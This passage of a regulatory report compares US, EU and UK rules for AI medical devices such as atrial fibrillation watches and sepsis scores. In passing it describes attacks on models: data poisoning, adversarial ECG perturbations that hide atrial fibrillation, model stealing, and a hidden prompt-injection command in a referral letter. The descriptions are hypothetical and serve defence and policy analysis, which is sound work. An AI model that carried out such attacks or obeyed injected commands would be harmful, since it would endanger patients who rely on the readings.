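Supporters of the wellness policy argue that the risks are too small to justify federal review. *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026) quotes the physician Jorge Nieva, who sees no need for the government to regulate fitness trackers or apps for relaxation and sleep. Another physician, Thomas Kingsley, says oversight has loosened but calls the change "a formal alignment with how these products were already being handled in practice". Lighter rules also let companies sell harmless features sooner and leave FDA reviewers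 more time for riskier devices.

Patients may take unreviewed readings to their doctors. The American Medical Association's survey found that wearable data already prompt some visits. A doctor who sees a blood pressure of 148/94 on a phone can't tell from the number whether the FDA has reviewed the watch. The FDA cautions that being covered by the wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

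A doctor can cheaply check a high reading with an ordinary arm cuff. A falsely normal reading is more dangerous because the wearer may never visit a doctor. The FDA would also be less likely to hear of any harm, since it does not intend to enforce injury reporting for these products.

### Routes to market for devices

A device that needs FDA review usually takes one of three routes. The last column comes from the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

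| Route | Which devices | What the manufacturer has to show | Plan to monitor performance after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already legally on sale | That the new device is substantially equivalent to the old one | Generally not required, unless the rules for that type of device call for it |
| De Novo classification | New types of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | The FDA may require one, and apply the same requirement to later devices of that type |
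| Premarket approval | Devices with the highest risk | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical data | The FDA may make one a condition of approval |

A device with AI can be equivalent to one without it if both have the same intended use and the AI doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. 510(k) clearance therefore doesn't show that a device improves patients' health. The FDA also generally doesn't check during a 510(k) review whether the company follows the quality regulation, which covers how manufacturers design, test and correct their devices.

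### Cybersecurity and planned updates

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the main binding law on the security of new devices. Congress added it in December 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A manufacturer that submits one for review has to:

- provide a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
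- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure, and supply updates and patches
- list the software components in the device, including open-source ones.

The component list helps a hospital quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its monitors. But section 524B applies only to submissions made since March 29, 2023, so an older monitor can stay in use without meeting it unless the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new FDA review. The section also doesn't cover wellness watches, because companies never submit them to the FDA.

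The FDA recommends particular tests in its cybersecurity guidance, though Section 524B does not prescribe any. The FDA updated the guidance in February 2026, when its new quality regulation took effect. The 2023 version set five objectives: authenticity (including data integrity), authorization, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices repeats them. The Contec patient monitor, which could download and run files without verifying them, would not meet the objectives for authenticity and updates. None of the five requires a model to give the right answer when an attacker slightly alters its input, although a manufacturer could treat that as part of integrity.

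AI models also need updates for ordinary reasons, such as a change in patients or sensors. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what risks it could bring. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without another submission.

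For example, the maker of an AF detector might plan to retrain its model every year on new recordings. The plan could allow the release of a new version only if sensitivity stays above 95% and specificity above 99% on a fixed set of test recordings. A new feature that detects heart attacks would need its own FDA review. Accuracy targets would not reveal whether retraining had made the model easier to fool, so a careful maker would also repeat the adversarial tests. The maker would have to protect the new training data too, because a model trained on poisoned data could otherwise reach every user without a new review.

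### The January 2025 draft on AI devices

The FDA's most detailed advice on AI devices is still a draft. In it, the FDA recommends that manufacturers generally test a model on data from different sites than those used to develop it, and keep the test data away from the developers. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. This external validation can reveal that a model relies on patterns specific to one hospital or scanner.

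Results for the whole population can hide poor performance in a smaller group, so under the draft, manufacturers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment, among other factors. They need enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if they make a specific claim about it. Otherwise, a "reasonable" number is enough. A test of a watch on 1,000 people might include only 20 women over 80 with AF. If the watch detected 18 of the 20 cases, its sensitivity in that group would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%.

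When a clinician makes the final decision, the FDA may want to know how well the clinician performs with the device, as well as how accurate the model is alone. Testing the clinician and device together would help reveal the kind of over-reliance researchers have found in experiments.

Under a good monitoring plan, the manufacturer would track changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data and how people use the device after release. It would also check for corrupted data, such as missing values or duplicate records. The plan would explain how the manufacturer will correct problems and inform users. However, the draft would let most 510(k) manufacturers decide whether to submit such a plan, as the table of routes shows.

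The draft lists seven AI risks that a cyberattack could cause or worsen. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Risk in the draft | Example for an ECG monitor |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds AF recordings labeled "normal" to the training data |
| Model inversion or stealing | An outsider submits many recordings and uses the answers to copy the model |
| Model evasion | A small change to a recording hides AF |
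| Data leakage | An attacker obtains patients' recordings from the training data |
| Overfitting | Tampering makes the model fit its training data so closely that it fails on slightly different recordings |
| Model bias | Someone manipulates the training data so that the model works worse for women |
| Performance drift | An attacker changes the input a little each week until accuracy falls |

Overfitting, bias and drift usually happen by accident. By including them, the FDA encourages manufacturers to consider an attack when a model gets worse.

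The draft calls for at least two security tests. Fuzz testing sends the software malformed input, such as an empty file or letters where it expects voltages, to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. In penetration testing, experts try to break into the system. Both can find serious flaws, but neither necessarily includes a calculated perturbation. An adversarial ECG is a valid file, so a monitor could pass both tests and still label AF "normal".

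The manufacturer also has to explain why its tests suit the risks of its model. An FDA reviewer could use this requirement to ask for adversarial tests, but the draft does not include them in the minimum.

The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict input checks to counter evasion. It asks manufacturers who use adversarial training to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. It also suggests adversarial training against poisoning. This is less convincing, because a model trained on a false label may only learn to give the false answer more reliably. Other suggestions, such as checking where data came from and using cryptographic codes to detect changes, address poisoning more directly.

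The draft's cybersecurity section does not specify how large a perturbation a model should withstand or what share of attacks may succeed. Two companies could therefore both claim to have dealt with evasion after tests of very different difficulty. A single threshold would have its own problems, since a limit in millivolts cannot be applied to a chatbot and a fixed limit could encourage developers to defend only against the attack it covers. The FDA could instead require each company to state its own limits and publish the results, which would let hospitals compare products without forcing every device to meet the same standard.

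In 2025 AAMI, a US organization that develops standards for medical devices, published CR515, a consensus report on the security of devices that use machine learning. AAMI can produce consensus reports faster than full standards. Manufacturers can use CR515 to plan their tests, but it is voluntary and does not fill the gap in the FDA's draft.

The draft was still not final on October 2, 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Guidance on pulse oximeters, which would replace the 2025 proposal to test them on people with a range of skin tones, is only on the second-tier list. The FDA is accepting comments on these priorities until November 30.

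### The discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper asks how the agency should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. It creates no duties for manufacturers.

The paper begins with a possible framework that would rate a product's risk on two axes. The FDA might use this framework to decide how much evidence to expect. The paper then compares testing a model to training and assessing doctors. A manufacturer would first run the model on benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases) and then confirm its performance in a clinical setting.

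Benchmarks can cover thousands of cases at little cost, including cases of prompt injection. For example, a test could give an assistant the same referral letter with and without a hidden command and compare the summaries. But the results depend on how the tester asks the question, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues found with triage. Clinical confirmation might reveal such problems, though it would take a very large study to test performance in rare emergencies.

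The FDA also describes several ways to monitor products after release, with closer monitoring for riskier ones. If the agency relied more on monitoring, it could accept less certainty before sale. Manufacturers would then reach the market sooner, and patients might gain a reviewed alternative to the general chatbots that many already use. But the first users would be exposed to errors that a longer study might have caught. Monitoring can also miss the most serious failures. For example, if a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to rest at home, the company may never learn what happened.

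The paper also discusses two kinds of AI that make responsibility harder to assign. Many medical products will rely on foundation models, large general models that another company develops and may change, so a product could behave differently even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. Agentic systems can take actions themselves, such as ordering a test, which gives clinicians less opportunity to catch a mistake.

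FDA officials have presented the paper as both supporting innovation and protecting patients. Acting Commissioner Kyle Diamantas stressed American leadership in AI, while Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device center, said the approach should safeguard patients and could become a model for other regulators. Companies, clinicians and the public can comment on the paper until October 19, 2026. Taylor reports that a draft guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for the new fiscal year.

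## European, British and international rules

In the European Union, a watch that detects atrial fibrillation (AF) comes under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 treats it as a medical device, and the AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for the model inside it. The AI Act mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples, which the main US law on device cybersecurity does not. But the AI Act's requirements won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and the EU may move them into its device rules.

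### Which software needs an outside assessor

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease, among other medical purposes, but not software for lifestyle and well-being. US law exempts some software whose reasoning a doctor can review. The MDR has no such exemption, so a sepsis score for doctors is a medical device in the EU even if they can check how it works.

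Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. Rule 11 of the MDR sets the class for software:

- Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm.
- Software that monitors processes in the body is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if it follows vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
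- All other software is in class I.

Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves. For the higher classes, they need a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation. For class IIa, it need only review the documentation for one representative device in each category.

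| Software | Likely class under Rule 11 | Notified body? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep and fitness trends with no medical purpose | Not a device | No | No |
| Watch notification of possible AF | IIa | Yes | Yes |
| Alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm in intensive care | IIb | Yes | Yes |
| Sepsis score that prompts treatment | IIb or III | Yes | Yes |

The last column follows from Article 6(1) of the AI Act. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. The MDR is on that list, so the MDR class determines whether most monitoring software is high-risk. Being high-risk under the AI Act does not change a device's MDR class, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains, so a watch feature can be high-risk AI and still be a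 class IIa device under the MDR.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act and clarified two points that affect monitors. A product that needs an outside assessment only because of its radio is not high-risk for that reason, so Bluetooth alone won't make a wellness watch high-risk. AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. AI that manages an insulin pump's battery could therefore still count as a safety component, since a flat battery can stop the insulin.

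### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 sets the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Omnibus left its wording alone. It has five paragraphs:

1. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of all three and perform consistently throughout its life.
2. The European Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
3. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must declare the system's accuracy and the measures used in the instructions for use.
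4. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or around it. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.
5. The system must resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, corrupted pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

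The third paragraph would make public some information that FDA summaries often omit. But it lets the provider choose the measure, so a company could declare the sensitivity and specificity it found in heart-clinic patients and never state the PPV for ordinary wearers.

The fourth paragraph deals with accidents such as a loose electrode or a dropped connection, and the fifth deals with attackers, whom it describes as "unauthorized third parties". That description is narrow, because a man who forges AF on his own watch for an insurance claim is an authorized user, and so is a hospital employee who alters a recording on a monitor she operates. The list of attacks in the same paragraph doesn't depend on who carries them out, so a regulator could still expect protection against both. Prompt injection is not on the list, but it fits the Act's description of adversarial examples as inputs designed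 to cause a model to make a mistake.

Like the FDA's draft, Article 15 gives no perturbation size or acceptable failure rate, so the notified body would have to decide whether a manufacturer's protection is "appropriate". National authorities can fine a company for breaking the rules, up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

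Under the Omnibus, a product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Medical device makers can't use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to products under the MDR, so they have to show compliance in some other way.

### Human oversight and the duties of hospitals

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, though, since training in AI did not fully protect doctors from GPT-4o's flawed suggestions.

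Article 26 covers deployers, the organizations and professionals who use the AI. A hospital with a high-risk monitoring tool must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must also monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

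If the hospital has reason to think the tool is endangering patients, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts voluntarily. A European hospital in the same position could be legally required to do so, and its report might warn other hospitals that use the same software. Someone who wears a watch at home has no such duties, because the Act excludes personal use from its definition of a deployer.

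A hospital can also become a provider without intending to. If it uses a general chatbot to sort emergency patients, it changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. The original developer would normally have to supply documentation, access for testing and a list of known failures. But under the Omnibus, it doesn't have to supply these if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a statement would have to prove that the model is safe without being able to inspect it.

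The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers AI of every risk level. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

### One technical file for two laws

Two EU advisory groups, one for medical devices and one for AI, wrote joint guidance on how the AI Act and medical device law apply together, dated June 19, 2025 in the European Commission's announcement (*MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). A manufacturer can add the AI Act's requirements to the quality system, technical documentation and post-market monitoring it already has for the MDR, as long as it fully meets both laws. According to GMP Publishing, the guidance also covers human oversight, data governance, how to explain a model's behavior, and the difference between a "user" in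 device law and a "deployer" in the AI Act.

The manufacturer of the watch that detects AF would add poisoned training data and perturbed ECGs to its existing risk file, the results of attacks to its test reports, and the declared accuracy to its instructions. One notified body would then assess all these documents in one procedure. This reduces paperwork but not security work, because the manufacturer still has to run every test that either law requires.

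Smaller companies can fill in a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies have to accept. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends such measures to firms with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover (or €129 million in assets).

### When the duties begin

The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm Cooley. Under it, the rules for high-risk AI apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. **The date for medical devices is therefore August 2, 2028.** It had been August 2, 2027, as DLA Piper noted before the change, and some guidance for manufacturers still gives the old date.

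Emergency triage software may be an exception, because Annex III lists it too. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that some devices may come under Annex III, where the earlier date applies. Under the Omnibus, such products go through the device assessment, but its preamble gives both dates without explaining which applies. A manufacturer of triage software would be safer planning for December 2027.

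A company that has sold even one unit of a model before the rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A monitor launched in July 2028 could stay on the market for years without meeting Article 15. Because a major security redesign would end the exemption, the maker has a reason to avoid one. Orrick reports that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. If public hospitals count as public authorities, this deadline would apply to many older ward monitors.

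It is also unclear whether enough notified bodies will be ready. According to the preamble, bodies approved under the MDR may assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months after the Omnibus entered into force. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. On a plain reading, a manufacturer that applies in spring 2028 will therefore need a body with separate approval under the AI Act. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, argues that such approval may be unavoidable and that an extra year does not make up for almost two years of little progress in setting up the national procedures.

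### Whether devices will leave the AI Act

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would largely take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct requirements. It would move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and Articles 14, 15 and 26 are not among them. The device rules would become the primary framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and the Commission could later add AI requirements to them.

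The European Parliament had wanted to make this move in the Omnibus itself, but the final version moved only machinery. The device revision is still going through the legislature. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several member states support a single framework for AI devices, while some want the Commission to have more powers to set AI requirements. The member states had not agreed on a common position. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament was expected to vote between December 14 and 17, then negotiate with the Council.

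**Manufacturers** want one set of rules. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices did not. It wants companies to meet the AI requirements through the device rules. Health Commissioner Olivér Várhelyi makes a similar case in Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*, promising more legal clarity and coherence.

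The strongest reply is in the preamble to the Omnibus, which says the AI Act's requirements complement product law and don't duplicate it. Those requirements address risks particular to AI, including bias, unpredictable behavior and attacks by third parties. The MDR requires manufacturers to protect software against unauthorized access, but it doesn't mention adversarial examples or poisoned training data. If the AI Act stopped covering devices before the Commission had written equivalent rules, its protection against these risks would lapse.

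**Notified bodies** see less at stake for developers. Team-NB, their association, thinks the substance would be the same either way, because the AI requirements would move into the MDR's list of safety and performance requirements. That is true only if the Commission copies them in full.

Patients could lose more from the move than manufacturers would gain, because device law puts most of its duties on the manufacturer. Without Article 26, a hospital would have no direct duty under the AI Act to train the staff who oversee a tool or to stop using it when it seems dangerous. The health committee appears to have noticed this gap. It supports removing redundant requirements, but it also wants health institutions that use high-risk devices to follow rules on documentation and human oversight. It would also give patient organizations a structured role in the group that writes guidance on device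 law.

Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that the proposal would move some software to a lower risk class. Software that dropped to class I would usually no longer need a notified body, in which case it would also no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1). The proposal would also extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days and reduce surveillance audits to one every two years.

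While these negotiations continue, the Omnibus offers a narrower solution. By August 2, 2027, the Commission has to identify where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it can then limit the overlapping AI requirements. (Orrick gives August 2028, but the regulation has the earlier date.) The Commission can limit Article 15 this way but not Article 26, so hospitals would keep their duties.

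### The United Kingdom

The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act. In Great Britain, monitoring software that counts as a device comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. These regulations are based on EU directives that predate Rule 11, so software such as a risk score can end up in class I, where its maker needs no outside assessment. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, and Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules. British patients may therefore benefit from Article 15 when a manufacturer sells the same product in the EU and Great Britain.

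Since June 2025, stricter rules in Great Britain have required manufacturers to actively collect data on how their devices perform after sale and to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days.

The MHRA uses the AI Airlock, a program that began in 2024, to test how to regulate newer products. Companies work through a regulatory problem with the agency and the NHS before the rules are settled. The pilot included a service from the company Newton's Tree that monitors AI tools for drops in performance after hospitals install them. A second phase with seven technologies followed in 2025. The Airlock is a way to learn what the rules should require. It is not a security test that every device must pass, and taking part does not amount to approval.

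In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework, which the MHRA planned to publish in 2026. The commission's recommendations would bind manufacturers only if the government wrote them into law.

### International principles and standards

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from the US, the EU, the UK and elsewhere. In January 2025 it published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. They include keeping training and test data independent, testing under clinically relevant conditions, assessing how people and the AI perform together, and monitoring models after release. The second principle calls for good security practices, but none of the ten deals specifically with adversarial attacks.

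Technical standards go into more detail. IEC 81001-5-1 covers security work throughout the life of health software, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Neither sets a threshold that an ECG monitor must meet. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognized European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Such standards could specify the attack methods and limits that Article 15 leaves open, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties. The Commission must now ask Europe's standards bodies for versions that cover the AI Act and product laws together.

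| Rule or document | What it says about adversarial testing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US: section 524B | Requires reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, with no mention of adversarial examples | Yes |
| US: FDA draft on AI devices | Suggests adversarial training, but leaves adversarial tests out of its minimum | No |
| EU: MDR | Requires information security, with no mention of adversarial examples | Yes |
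| EU: AI Act, Article 15 | Requires measures against adversarial examples and poisoning where appropriate, but specifies no test | Yes, for devices from August 2, 2028 |
| EU: MDCG 2025-6 | Explains how to document AI Act requirements in the device file | No |
| UK: Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | No mention | Yes |
| IMDRF principles | Call for good security practices | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Describes ways to assess robustness, with no pass mark for medical devices | No |
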